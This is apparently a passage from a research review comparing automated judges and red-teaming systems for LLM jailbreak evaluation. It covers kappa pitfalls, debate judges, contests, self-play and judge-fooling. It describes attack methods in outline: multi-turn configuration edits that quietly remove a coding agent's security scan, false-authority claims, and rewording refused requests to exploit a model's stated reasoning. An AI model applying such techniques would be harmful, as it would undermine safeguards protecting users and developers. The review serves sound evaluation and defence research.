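Lin and colleagues report only kappa for their judges, so nobody can tell from their results how many missed harms the debate recovered. Suppose 300 of 1,000 replies are harmful, which is close to the average attack success rate in HAJailBench. Two quite different judges could both move from 0.57 to 0.73:

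| Hypothetical judge | Harmful replies caught (of 300) | Harmless replies flagged (of 700) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge, before debate | 171 | 35 | 0.57 |
| Lenient judge, after debate | 226 | 35 | 0.73 |
| Suspicious judge, before debate | 270 | 175 | 0.57 |
| Suspicious judge, after debate | 270 | 90 | 0.73 |

The lenient judge finds 55 more harmful replies, while the suspicious judge finds no additional ones and only withdraws 85 false alarms. The difference would matter a great deal to a company that wants to know which harmful replies its chatbot gives. With a defender in the system, the suspicious judge's pattern is at least as plausible as the lenient judge's.

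Kappa also varies with the data, so values from different benchmarks can't be compared. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) checks four judges against human labels in two settings. In one, a GPT-4 judge and the classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of jailbreak tests, both had a kappa of 0.64. In the other, the classifier's kappa was 0.80 and GPT-4's was 0.69.

### Pooling judges without a debate

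In *JAILJUDGE* (Liu and colleagues, 2024), several agents judge the same reply, and further voting and reasoning stages combine their opinions into a verdict. No agent has to attack or defend the reply. Liu and colleagues also report that a defence called GuardShield cut the attack success rate from 40.46% to 0.15%. This rate counts only the attacks that get through, so a defence that blocked every reply would reduce it to zero.

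In their survey *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven automated judges on 300 human-labelled items and found that a "Multi-Agent judge" came closest to the human labels. Its overall attack success rate differed from the human figure by 0.34 percentage points, or about one reply in 300, and its F1 score was 0.99. This judge was JailJudge's, in which three agents vote, not Lin and colleagues' system. The result supports pooling opinions but is not evidence about whether a critic should face a defender.

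Even for pooling, the evidence is weaker than it looks. A judge that missed 30 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 30 harmless ones would match the human success rate exactly, so the 0.34 figure is weak evidence by itself. The F1 score is better evidence, but it fits poorly with another of the survey's results. Agreement among the human annotators was 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters. Adding a rater who nearly always agrees with the human majority should raise that figure, but Xu and colleagues report 0.80 for the multi-agent judge.

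They also report 0.80 for LlamaGuard, a small model trained to classify unsafe text, which ran 47 times faster and used an eighteenth of the tokens. In Lin and colleagues' test, LlamaGuard 3 had a kappa of −0.01, no better than guessing. The versions and the data may differ, and Lin and colleagues had to convert LlamaGuard's yes-or-no answers to their ten-point scale, which could have introduced errors. Such a large gap is a reason to distrust any ranking of judges based on a single benchmark.

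### Tying the argument to a written policy

*CourtGuard*, by Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), has an attacker and a defender argue from written policies. The system searches its stored policy documents for the passages most similar to the reply. The attacker argues that the reply breaks those rules and could lead to real harm. The defender looks for exemptions, such as research or education, and argues that the information is easy to find elsewhere or hard to act on. After two rounds, the judge rates the regulatory threat and the practical threat from 1 to 3 each. A total of 3 or less means safe, 4 is borderline, and 5 or 6 is unsafe.

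Across eight benchmarks, CourtGuard on the open model GPT-OSS-20B averaged 87% accuracy. A vote among agents on the same model averaged 86%, as did JailJudge, and a lone judge told to reason first averaged 85%. These gaps are too small to conclude much from. Suleymanov and colleagues also published recall and specificity (the share of harmless replies correctly passed) for a set of replies that three people had labelled, covering nine kinds of attack. These two measures separate missed harmful replies from wrongly flagged harmless ones, which kappa combines into a single number.

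| Judge | Model | Recall | False alarm rate | Recall minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone judge, told to reason | GPT-OSS-20B | 79% | 21% | 58 points |
| Vote among agents | GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 24% | 57 points |
| JailJudge | GPT-OSS-20B | 91% | 7% | 83 points |
| CourtGuard, one round | GPT-OSS-20B | 96% | 11% | 85 points |
| CourtGuard, two rounds | GPT-OSS-20B | 96% | 12% | 84 points |
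| Lone judge, told to reason | Llama-3-70B | 74% | 21% | 53 points |
| Vote among agents | Llama-3-70B | 70% | 19% | 51 points |
| JailJudge | Llama-3-70B | 79% | 5% | 74 points |
| CourtGuard, one round | Llama-3-70B | 83% | 6% | 76 points |
| CourtGuard, two rounds | Llama-3-70B | 88% | 6% | 82 points |

A plain vote was no better than one judge that reasoned. JailJudge's extra stages helped a lot, cutting both misses and false alarms. On GPT-OSS-20B, CourtGuard caught 5 percentage points more of the harmful replies than JailJudge but wrongly flagged 4 points more of the harmless ones, so it mostly lowered the threshold for flagging. On Llama-3-70B it distinguished harmful from harmless replies better, with recall up 9 points and false alarms up only 1. The second round of argument also helped on Llama-3-70B but did nothing on GPT-OSS-20B.

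The debate may not explain CourtGuard's performance, however, because knowing the labelling policy seems to help almost as much. The annotators had labelled these replies according to a safety policy from MLCommons, an industry body, and CourtGuard could look that policy up. With instructions written around the same policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reached 90% recall and 7% false alarms in a single pass, without any debate.

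Suleymanov and colleagues' own comparison supports the same conclusion. On data from JailJudge, GPT-OSS-20B scored 81.7% without retrieved policies, 84.0% when its agents debated with the MLCommons policy, and 88.7% when they also had OpenAI's usage policies. For Llama-3-70B the figures were 83.3%, 82.3% and 87.0%. For both models, adding OpenAI's policies improved the score more than introducing debate and the MLCommons policy together.

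This design makes the rules easy to change. When given Wikipedia's vandalism policy instead, CourtGuard classified 90 of 100 edits correctly, compared with 86 for the plain model and 90 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

### Giving each agent its own kind of harm

RADAR divides the search instead of assigning sides to argue. An auditor checks the reply against explicit rules. A detector looks for hidden risks, such as euphemisms or partial instructions that a user could complete elsewhere. A critic then challenges both on whether the auditor is too rigid and whether the risks the detector raises are realistic, and they revise their assessments. After up to three rounds, an arbiter decides. Each role runs on a different developer's model: GPT-5, Grok-3, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The economists' model of interest groups favours a similar arrangement, in which each investigator has a separate topic.

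Chen and colleagues tested RADAR on 800 hard cases, drawn from 17 attack methods on four chatbots and labelled by three experts. RADAR judged 97.4% of them correctly, compared with 90.2% for LlamaGuard 3, the best single judge. RADAR's four models scored 91.8% when they only voted, and 92.6% when they debated without roles before voting. Open debate therefore added about six correct judgements in 800, and the roles and arbiter together added about 38 more.

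The headline claim of a 28.87% improvement over the strongest baseline matches the relative gain on a single public dataset, DiaSafety, where accuracy rose from 61.3% to 79.0%. On two other public datasets, the gains over the best single judge were 4.7 and 13.3 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues don't fully separate misses from false alarms in RADAR's results, but they report accuracy on the harmful replies, which allows a rough estimate. Llama 3.1 caught only 70% of the explicit harms and 44% of the implicit ones, yet it was right on 89.6% of the whole set, so at most about a third of the 800 replies were harmful. RADAR therefore wrongly flagged no more than about 3% of the harmless replies, while DeepSeek-R1 alone wrongly flagged at least 7%. RADAR also caught 94% to 98% of the harmful replies, depending on the type, compared with 80% to 82% for DeepSeek-R1, so its gain didn't come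 just from flagging more replies.

Two features of the test may have inflated this gain. First, Chen and colleagues selected cases on which GPT-5 had answered "uncertain", which put GPT-5 at a disadvantage as a lone judge. Second, RADAR's auditor received a list of safety guidelines, while the lone judges and the voting panel got a general instruction to check whether the reply was safe. On vulnerable code, a better prompt for the lone judge closed most of the gap with VulTrial, and it might do the same here.

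Chen and colleagues also argue that models judge their own replies leniently, because each of the four models missed more harms in its own output than RADAR did. But models judging alone generally missed more harms than RADAR no matter who wrote the reply, so this comparison can't show whether they favour their own.

### Gathering the evidence first

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed a different source of error. Jailbreaks often wrap a request in role-play or code, which fills the reply with material unrelated to the harmful question. JailMeter removes this material before the reply is judged. One agent splits the reply into chunks, and another selects those that bear on the original question. Two more agents score the selection for relevance and brevity, and the selecting agent revises it until the combined score stops rising. A final agent sees only the selected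 evidence and decides whether it answers the question.

The test set, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them an outright refusal. Huang and colleagues' human labels count 73 as successful attacks. They published precision and recall for each version of the system, from which the actual numbers of errors follow:

| Version, running on GPT-4o mini | Harmful replies missed (of 73) | Harmless replies flagged (of 257) | Accuracy |
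|---|---|---|---|
| Final agent alone | 18 | 22 | 87.9% |
| Evidence selected once | 12 | 18 | 90.9% |
| Full system, with repeated revision | 4 | 5 | 97.3% |

This is the clearest two-sided gain among these systems, although the system that produced it doesn't set agents against each other. Its revising agents edit the evidence and never argue that the reply is harmful or harmless.

JailMeter did not do as well when Mu (2026) repeated the test with another model. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu ran JailMeter and four other prompted judges on a version of Qwen3.8-27B modified not to refuse harmful material, and compared them with HarmBench's own classifier. JADES, which breaks the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, did best. On JailMeter-Eva, a dataset built by JailMeter's designers, JADES reached 95.2% accuracy with a false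 alarm rate of 3.9%. JailMeter finished behind JADES, StrongREJECT and HarmBench on that dataset.

StrongREJECT checks for refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. Its results moved in the opposite direction. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, Huang and colleagues measured an F1 score of 37.5% and a recall of 26%. With the newer Qwen model, Mu measured an F1 score of 85.0% on the same replies. The choice of judge model seems to matter at least as much as the judging procedure.

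Nearly all the evidence on harmful replies comes from small or older models. Lin and colleagues used Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, Suleymanov and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3-70B, and Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini. RADAR used the strongest models, which date from 2025. None of these experiments measures how much a critic and a defender would add to a leading model of late 2026. Huang and colleagues also warn that attackers could target the judge itself, which a fixed set of replies cannot test.

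### What counts as harmful

Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. The three annotators for CourtGuard's test agreed at a kappa of 0.79. A judge that scores around 0.8 against such labels may agree with them about as well as another person would, and further gains might only mean that it has learned the habits of one group of annotators.

The datasets also apply different standards. Suleymanov and colleagues describe a reply in JailJudge's data in which a chatbot cheerfully agrees to help write a fake news article that causes panic. The reply is labelled safe, which they consider a mistake because the policy forbids encouraging a crime. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the reply completely answers the question, so an offer to help without the article would be a failed attack. The "prophet's tea" reply would probably fail by that standard too, although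 RADAR's four agents judged it clearly harmful.

JailbreakRadar, another judge that Huang and colleagues tested, counts a reply as harmful if it is relevant and adds something of its own, even if the answer is incomplete or fictional. It flagged 72 of the 73 successful attacks in JailMeter-Eva, but also 233 of the 257 replies that humans had labeled as failed attacks. Its verdicts put the attack success rate across all 330 replies at 92%, compared with 22% under the human labels.

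## Live attack and defence: what moving opponents reveal

A judge that scores fixed replies can only assess conversations that have already happened. In a live attack, the attacker uses the target's replies and the judge's scores to choose its next message, and continues until the judge marks the attack as successful or the attempts run out.

Some failures appear only in a live exchange. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Over six turns, the attacker asked for routine edits to configuration files, which together removed a security scan from the project's automated checks. A reviewer who saw only one request would find nothing wrong with it. A fixed test set could include the whole sequence, but only after somebody had thought of it, and the sequence might fail against an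 agent that answers the second request differently.

### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

Targets also have different weaknesses, so an attacker that learns from replies should do better than one that works through a list. A 2025 contest let university teams test this against opponents that were also learning. Five teams attacked and five defended. The defenders all built on an 8-billion-parameter coding model that Amazon had made for the contest. The organisers' paper, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), describes a steady supply of annotated data to help the teams improve.

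*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025), from NOVA University of Lisbon (unrelated to Amazon's Nova), describes an attacker with a planner that chooses which kind of attack to try. The team tested several planners in the laboratory. Each started with the results of 200 conversations that rotated through seven kinds of attack, then chose the attacks for another 200. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, continuing the rotation succeeded 29% of the time, while planners that favoured whatever had worked before succeeded 57% to 71% of the time. The gains were much smaller against weaker targets. On Llama 3.1 8B, the reported success rate rose from 78% to about 85%, but the counts for the separate attacks under rotation add up to 82%, which would leave a gain of only about 3 points.

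An attacker can raise its success rate without finding more flaws. One planner used a single attack, code completion, in 147 of its 200 conversations with Llama. The attack worked 86% of the time, the same rate as under rotation. Another planner stopped using two of the seven attacks. For the tournaments, Horal and colleagues chose a planner that gives a bonus to rarely tried attacks, partly to keep its attempts spread out.

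In the first tournament, RedTWIZ had four kinds of attack and no planner, and it succeeded 27.83% of the time. In the second, it had seven kinds and a planner, and its success rate rose to 34.93%. In the third, it had refined attacks and another planner to pick the type of malicious goal, but its success rate fell to 12.29%. Horal and colleagues attribute the drop to tougher defenders. Both sides had changed, so the drop doesn't measure the defenders' progress alone, but it suggests that a success rate against one version of a system is a poor guide to the rate against the next.

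RedTWIZ exposed a weakness specific to some of its opponents. Requests to translate code from other languages into Python succeeded 63% and 76.7% of the time against two of the five defenders. People came up with this attack, suspecting that models trained heavily on Python would handle other languages less reliably, and the planner identified which defenders were vulnerable to it.

PurpCorn-PLAN from the University of Illinois won among the defenders and Purdue's PurCL among the attackers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* (2025). PurCL's leaders describe their method in *ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). They had re-implemented 17 published attacks, most of which hide the request in a story or another odd setting, and found that recent defences stopped them easily. ASTRA therefore uses only requests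 that a programmer might really make.

ASTRA first maps these requests by type of bug, coding context, language feature and task, and looks for borderline cases on which its checkers disagree. In one case, a code scanner flagged a program that used unchecked input, but some models called it safe because a variable's name contained "trusted". Against a live target, ASTRA shifts its sampling of such cases towards the areas where the target fails. When the target refuses, ASTRA asks for its reasoning, looks for a weak step, and rewords the request to exploit it.

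ASTRA got insecure code from hardened systems more than 50% of the time and dangerous security advice more than 70% of the time. It found 11% to 66% more issues than existing techniques, though that count doesn't separate new kinds of failure from further examples of known ones. Still, the 17 older attacks had failed against similar defences, so a test set of those attacks would have missed much of what ASTRA found.

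### Models that put each other under pressure

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) puts models under pressure from other models. Three models answer the same harmful request, read one another's replies and revise their own over three rounds. LlamaGuard then labels every reply as safe or unsafe. If any reply is unsafe, another model writes a short lesson about what went wrong, which the system stores for later debates. In the most effective version, an extra "Socratic" agent questions the replies.

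The table shows the share of HarmBench replies that LlamaGuard labelled unsafe. The first trio has small Mistral, Llama and Phi models, and the second has somewhat larger Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

| Method | First trio | Second trio |
|---|---|---|
| Each model answers once | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Each revises its reply alone | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Debate among the three | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| Debate with a Socratic agent | 21.0% | 28.9% |
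| Each revises alone, following written rules | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| Socratic debate, lessons stored as text | 15.2% | 6.4% |
| Socratic debate, lessons stored as text and by fine-tuning | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| Socratic debate, lessons turned into filters | 3.6% | 0.2% |

Debate beat unguided revision, as well as drawing five independent replies from each model, which left the second trio's average at 42.7%. A written set of rules did better than any debate without memory, but it did worse than the debate on a second benchmark, CoSafe. Much of the improvement on HarmBench seems to come from having guidance to follow, whether from people or earlier debates. The filters go further and reject requests that resemble earlier failures before the models see them.

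Some safe replies became unsafe during the debate, so a test that stopped at the first reply would have missed these failures. Llama and Phi often began with short, cautious answers, then gave unsafe ones as the other agents engaged them. A version with a "devil" that challenges each reply and an "angel" that supports it caused the most reversals, while the Socratic agent caused fewer but needed fewer steps. Ending each debate once all three replies were safe cut model calls by nearly half, but it also missed some of the late failures. That left fewer lessons to learn from, and the error rate rose from 16.0% to 17.8%.

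### Keeping the explanation as well as the attack

When a stored attack stops working, it is hard to tell whether the developer fixed the weakness or the wording doesn't suit the new target. Mao and colleagues' system, AHA, therefore records why an attack works. Before each attempt, one agent states a hypothesis about the target's weakness and an observation that would refute it. Other agents write the attack, run it against the target in an isolated workspace and compare the result with the hypothesis.

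An explanation counts only if it has at least three confirmations, including one from a successful attack, and a confidence score of at least 0.6. The score is (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of confirmations and n the number of conclusive tests. Three confirmations are therefore enough in four tests (0.67) but not in five (0.57). Every ten attempts, a critic with no memory of the earlier work audits the explanations, partly to catch any that exploit the scoring.

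Mao and colleagues tested AHA on two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running three models. After the search, AHA had one attempt at each new task, with no feedback. The table averages the success rates over all six targets. AutoRISE was the best overall of five rival search methods. The last row uses the attacks that the benchmarks' designers published.

| Source of the attacks | AgentHazard | AgentDyn | DTap | Average |
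|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 76.1% | 22.6% | 42.2% | 47.0% |
| AutoRISE | 54.1% | 6.3% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| Published attacks, no search | 60.0% | 8.0% | 42.9% | 37.0% |

The paper's headline result is AHA's 14.2-point lead over AutoRISE. AHA's lead over the published attacks, which are a fixed test set, is smaller, at 10 points, because those attacks also did better on average than all five rival methods. On DTap, AHA has no lead over the published attacks. AHA also searched with stronger models than its rivals did. When Mao and colleagues gave it the same model as its rivals, Qwen-3.7-Max, and tested it on one target, it led the best rival by 11 points on AgentDyn and by 1 on DTap, and tied on AgentHazard.

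AHA produced 117 explanations, which fall into eight families. The largest family, claims of authority, covers cases where an agent accepts an assertion of ownership without checking it. It appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations of agent, model and benchmark. Several families were already known, since RedTWIZ's list of attack styles included false authority, role-play and hypothetical scenarios. AHA's more original contribution is identifying the condition that lets each kind of attack succeed.

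Checks aimed at those conditions, such as verifying authorisation before a privileged action, cut attack success on AgentHazard from 76.1% to 35.0%, 14.4 points lower than with the best general-purpose defence. However, Mao and colleagues replayed attacks designed for the unpatched agents. An attacker that could adapt to the patches would be a harder test.

AHA's critic does much the same job as a refuter. In one setting, removing it barely changed the success rate during the search, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered success on new tasks by 17.8 points. Without the critic, AHA apparently kept more explanations that fitted only the cases it had already seen. Averaged across all settings, removing the refutation condition lowered success by 13.4 points, compared with about 6 for removing the critic.

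### Defenders that learn from attacks

*BlueCodeAgent* (Guo, Nie et al., 2026) uses attacks to improve a defender without retraining it. Its red team generates biased and malicious requests, hidden instructions, and pairs of vulnerable and secure programs. When a new item arrives, the defender retrieves the most similar examples, turns them into rules and judges the item by those rules. With GPT-4o, the defender's F1 score averaged 14.7% higher across four tasks than with a plain prompt. It also outperformed a vote among three other models that had discussed the item.

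The rules made the model more likely to call code vulnerable, so BlueCodeAgent adds an execution test. It writes a test for the suspected flaw, runs it in isolation and reconsiders its verdict, which cut false alarms by an average of 19.3%. Like a refuter, the test can't catch a flaw the model missed. The lessons helped with kinds of risk that the red team hadn't covered, but in three of the four tasks the evaluation included items from the same red-team process that had supplied the lessons. The red team also doesn't attack the improved defender.

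Self-play trains the attacker and defender against each other. In a 2023 system by Ge and colleagues, which Asad and colleagues describe as a forerunner, one model wrote harmful prompts and the target trained on safe responses, over repeated rounds. The weakness of training in turns is that each side learns against a fixed opponent. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one model in both roles at the same time, while a separate reward model decides which side wins.

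Across five Llama and Qwen models, this method made the attacks 17.80% more diverse on a measure of sentence similarity. It also improved safety across 14 benchmarks, by 95% in the best case. Greater diversity is evidence that the attacker isn't just repeating itself, but two differently worded attacks may still exploit the same weakness.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender will respond safely to any attack. The game's scores come from the reward model, so the guarantee depends on how accurately that model scores safety. The proof also doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. It could instead cycle between strategies, a risk that Irving and colleagues raised for debate. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes DARWIN, a system that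 keeps an evolving pool of jailbreak strategies, which should make such cycles less likely.

Researchers disagree about whether the judge should learn alongside the attacker and defender. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), one model attacks and defends, and an outside judge scores each reply from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance). *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge as well, on the grounds that a fixed judge can't stay reliable for long. Training could stop the judge from falling behind, but it also removes the only fixed standard, and if all three roles drift together, the scores inside the loop may not show it.

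### When the attacker fools the judge

In all these loops, an attack counts as a success when the judge calls the reply harmful, even if it isn't. An attacker can therefore succeed just by making enough attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. After 1,000 attempts, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one "success", though the target handled every one safely.

An attacker that optimises its prompts against a judge may learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. One RedTWIZ attack evolves its prompts over 2,000 rounds, keeping those that score highest. When Horal and colleagues replaced LlamaGuard with their own judge as the scorer, measured success rose from 45% to 51% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 76% to 86% against Amazon Nova Pro. They attribute the rise to a scorer better suited to the task. But the same judge also helped to measure the final results,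 so some of the gain may come from prompts that fool it. RedDebate has a similar problem because it uses LlamaGuard both to select which replies produce lessons and to grade the outcome, although Asad and colleagues checked LlamaGuard's labels against human ones.

The judge's false alarms also misdirect the attacker. In RedTWIZ's tests, a large Llama model caught 98.8% of the malicious code, but its published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged nearly 90% of the harmless conversations. Horal and colleagues chose a smaller, specially trained judge that caught 75% of the malicious code and flagged only about 15% of the harmless conversations, because false alarms would lead the planner to favour attacks that had not worked.

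Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, measured the problem in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which is unrelated to Yagubyan's similarly titled study. They ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. People then rated 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT, an automated judge, had flagged, and found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) The raters' standard was also generous to the attackers, since it counted partial compliance as harmful even if the information was wrong.

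The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. The judges' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and in one case it fell to 45%. Moving the threshold for "harmful" didn't help. Depending on the attack, JailJudge had only a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a random harmful reply above a random harmless one.

Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request, gained the most from these errors. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Raters also did not find that replies became consistently more harmful as the attacks continued optimising.

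The "coin flip" result comes from a deliberately hard sample. StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply in it as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals that most judges handle well. If 900 of 1,000 replies are plain refusals, a judge that gets all of those right and guesses on the rest is 95% accurate, but the attack success rate depends on the other 100. Nobody rated the replies StrongREJECT didn't flag, so the study can't show how many harmful ones it missed.

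Using several judges did not solve the problem. Their average scores did not clearly match the human ratings, and for some requests almost all the judges agreed on the wrong answer. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on replies that all the other judges had misjudged. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy on those replies would have been about the same as their overall accuracy. Pooling had worked better on some of the fixed sets of replies in the previous section.

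The researchers propose three remedies:

- **Collect several flagged replies for each request.** Stopping at the first one leaves a high chance that the only "success" is a false alarm.
- **Correct the success rate for precision.** If an attack has a reported success rate of 80% but people confirm only 30% of a sample of flagged replies, the corrected rate is 24%.
- **Use requests that are easier to judge.** Keeping the 41 requests on which the judges did best raised their average accuracy to 70%, from a starting point that the paper gives as both 53% and 57%.

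The precision correction looks the most useful, but precision varies with the attack and the target, so each combination needs new human labels. Restricting the requests makes the measurement steadier but may leave out subtle harms, such as propaganda, that most need testing. The researchers also chose the 41 requests using the same judges' results, so accuracy on new replies may be lower than 70%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes another way to involve people. In a public contest held that year, automated judges gave quick initial verdicts on attacks against 22 models, and human experts decided appeals.

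A small pilot at Montclair State University found less serious disagreement between judges. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and had the same three models score every reply from 1 to 5. Pairs of judges gave the same score only 41% to 60% of the time, but most of the disagreement was over whether a refusal was "hard" or "soft", which doesn't affect the success rate. All three judges agreed on each of the four successful attacks.

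Three of those successes came in the first round, so only one depended on adaptation. In that one, the attacker presented a refused phishing request as a security-awareness exercise. The other 11 conversations ended in refusals. Each pairing of request and target had only one conversation, which is too few to rank the models or determine whether persistence helps the attacker.

The attacker was also unreliable. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues had trained it for the role because ordinary models refuse about 85% of requests to write attacks. In trial runs of 30 turns, it gradually dropped its goal, adopted the target's friendly tone and began thanking the target for its insights. A target can therefore appear to withstand a long attack when the attacker has stopped attacking.

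## Grading ordinary answers: opposed roles against a lone judge or a vote

An attacker, a defender and a judge need at least three model calls per item, so they may beat a lone judge simply because of the extra calls. Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested a vote among several judges working alone, so their results don't rule this out. Researchers have tested it more directly on essays, summaries, chat replies and exam questions, using human grades or an answer key as the standard.

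### Systems that beat a lone judge

In ChatEval (2023), several agents with different personas discuss an answer before they rate it. One might focus on facts and another on style. According to Yu, this raised the correlation with human ratings by roughly 10% to 16% over a single agent, and the benefit shrank when every agent had the same persona. DEBATE (2024) added a critic that plays devil's advocate against a scorer's proposed grade, while a commander runs the exchange. DEBATE and CourtEval, which also has a defender, both beat earlier single-agent graders on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings.

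The largest gain in Yu's review came from giving a single judge more evidence, without any opposing roles. On 55 software-development tasks, the judge could inspect every step of another agent's work. In one comparison, it disagreed with the human majority 0.3% of the time, while a judge that saw only the final output disagreed 31% of the time.

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) gives each competing answer its own advocates, who argue before a judge and an optional jury. One version collects several defences of each answer in a single round. The other uses one advocate per answer and runs for several rounds, until the scores settle or a budget runs out. Harrasse and colleagues report closer agreement with human judgments than earlier methods on three benchmarks, and less favouritism towards long or first-placed answers. They also prove that, under mild assumptions,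 the risk of ranking the worse answer first approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. This result can hold only if the arguments favour the better answer on average. If the worse answer has the more persuasive advocate, further rounds will make the judge surer of the wrong answer.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that debate among judges beats a majority vote, which is a harder baseline than a lone judge. The judges read one another's reasoning and revise their verdicts. After each round, the system fits a distribution to the group's verdicts, and it stops the debate once that distribution barely changes between rounds, to avoid unnecessary rounds.

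### A strict agent and a lenient one

Minsoo Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Consensus: Downward Bias and Role Asymmetry* (2026), which is unrelated to the 2025 *Beyond Consensus* on agreeable judges. They had six small or mid-sized models grade 600 Korean essays and 700 SummEval summaries from 1 to 5. The lone judge graded each text once. The debate used two agents, a strict one prompted to assume the text had flaws and a lenient one prompted to give it the benefit of the doubt. The two then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own four times. The final grade was the average of their scores.

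In the table, "error" is the root-mean-square difference from the human scores, and "ranking" is the rank correlation with them.

| Method | Essays: error | Essays: ranking | Essays: mean score | Summaries: error | Summaries: ranking | Summaries: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 3.49 | – | – | 4.29 |
| Lone judge | 0.64 | 0.50 | 3.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 3.94 |
| Strict agent alone | 0.97 | 0.50 | 2.73 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 3.67 |
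| Lenient agent alone | 0.58 | 0.48 | 3.57 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 4.23 |
| Strict and lenient in debate | 0.94 | 0.42 | 2.90 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 3.83 |
| Two neutral agents in debate | 0.73 | 0.45 | 3.25 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 3.96 |

The lone judge beat the strict-lenient debate on both measures, with one call instead of ten. The strict agent influenced the result more than the lenient one did. The debate gave the essays an average score of 2.90, below the midpoint of 3.15 between the two agents' scores.

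Compared with the neutral lone judge, the lenient prompt raised summary scores by 0.29 and the strict prompt lowered them by 0.26. The strict prompt had a much larger effect only on the essays, at 0.61 against 0.23 for the lenient prompt. Minsoo Song and colleagues conclude that a lenient prompt has only about a tenth of the effect of a strict one, but they measured both effects from the human average, and the neutral lone judge already graded below that.

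Working alone, the strict agent ranked the texts about as well as the lone judge. It marked everything down without getting better or worse at telling good texts from bad, much like the eager judge in the first section. The debate made the ranking worse on average, but mainly for GPT-4o-mini and the two smaller Gemma models. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rank correlation fell from 0.534 to 0.527 on essays but rose from 0.590 to 0.612 on summaries.

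Two neutral agents caused a much smaller loss, so most of the loss came from the opposed roles rather than the discussion. But this design takes an average instead of having a judge weigh the two cases. In CourtEval, which improved results on the same set of summaries, the grader reads both sides' arguments and then sets the final grade. The result is therefore stronger evidence against negotiated grades than against a trial with a separate judge.

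### A critic with orders to disagree

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, left the verdict to a single judge. The judge compares two answers, a critic attacks its verdict, and the judge keeps or revises it. As in ChatEval, the prompt encourages the critic to reach a different verdict from the judge's. Ma and colleagues reran each comparison after a change that should not affect the verdict: swapping the order of the answers, padding one of them, claiming that most people prefer one, or asking the judge to reason first.

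One round of criticism made verdicts less stable in every pairing of models tested. When GPT-4o-mini judged alone, 79% of its verdicts on one benchmark stayed the same after the order of the answers was swapped. With a copy of itself as critic, that share fell to 67% after one round and 65% after three. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, dropped from 82% to 72%.

Ma and colleagues interpret the drop as amplified bias, but noise could also cause it. A critic that argues against every verdict it receives will sometimes get a correct one overturned. A judge that flips more or less at random will seem to be swayed by order, length and popularity, and stability did fall under all four changes. Ma and colleagues measured consistency, not accuracy, so the experiment can't show how many of the overturned verdicts had been right.

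Criticism does not always have this effect. When the critic was a model modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it, 83% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts after three rounds stayed the same when the answers were swapped, more than when it judged alone. Ma and colleagues also tested a "meta-judge" that reads several independent verdicts and then picks one or writes its own. Overall, its consistency stayed within about 2% of a lone judge's. On a second benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's consistency under a swap rose from 79% to 85% when it had four verdicts to read.

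An agent's title can also sway a discussion. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues gave some ChatEval agents authoritative roles and followed them over 12 turns. Agents cast as experts or admired figures influenced the others more than agents with formal authority did. Calling an attacker a "senior security expert" may therefore make it more persuasive without helping it find more flaws.

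### Right answers lost in discussion

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied groups of three agents that answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. They recorded each group's majority answer before any discussion and again after two rounds. They tested ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B on three benchmarks.

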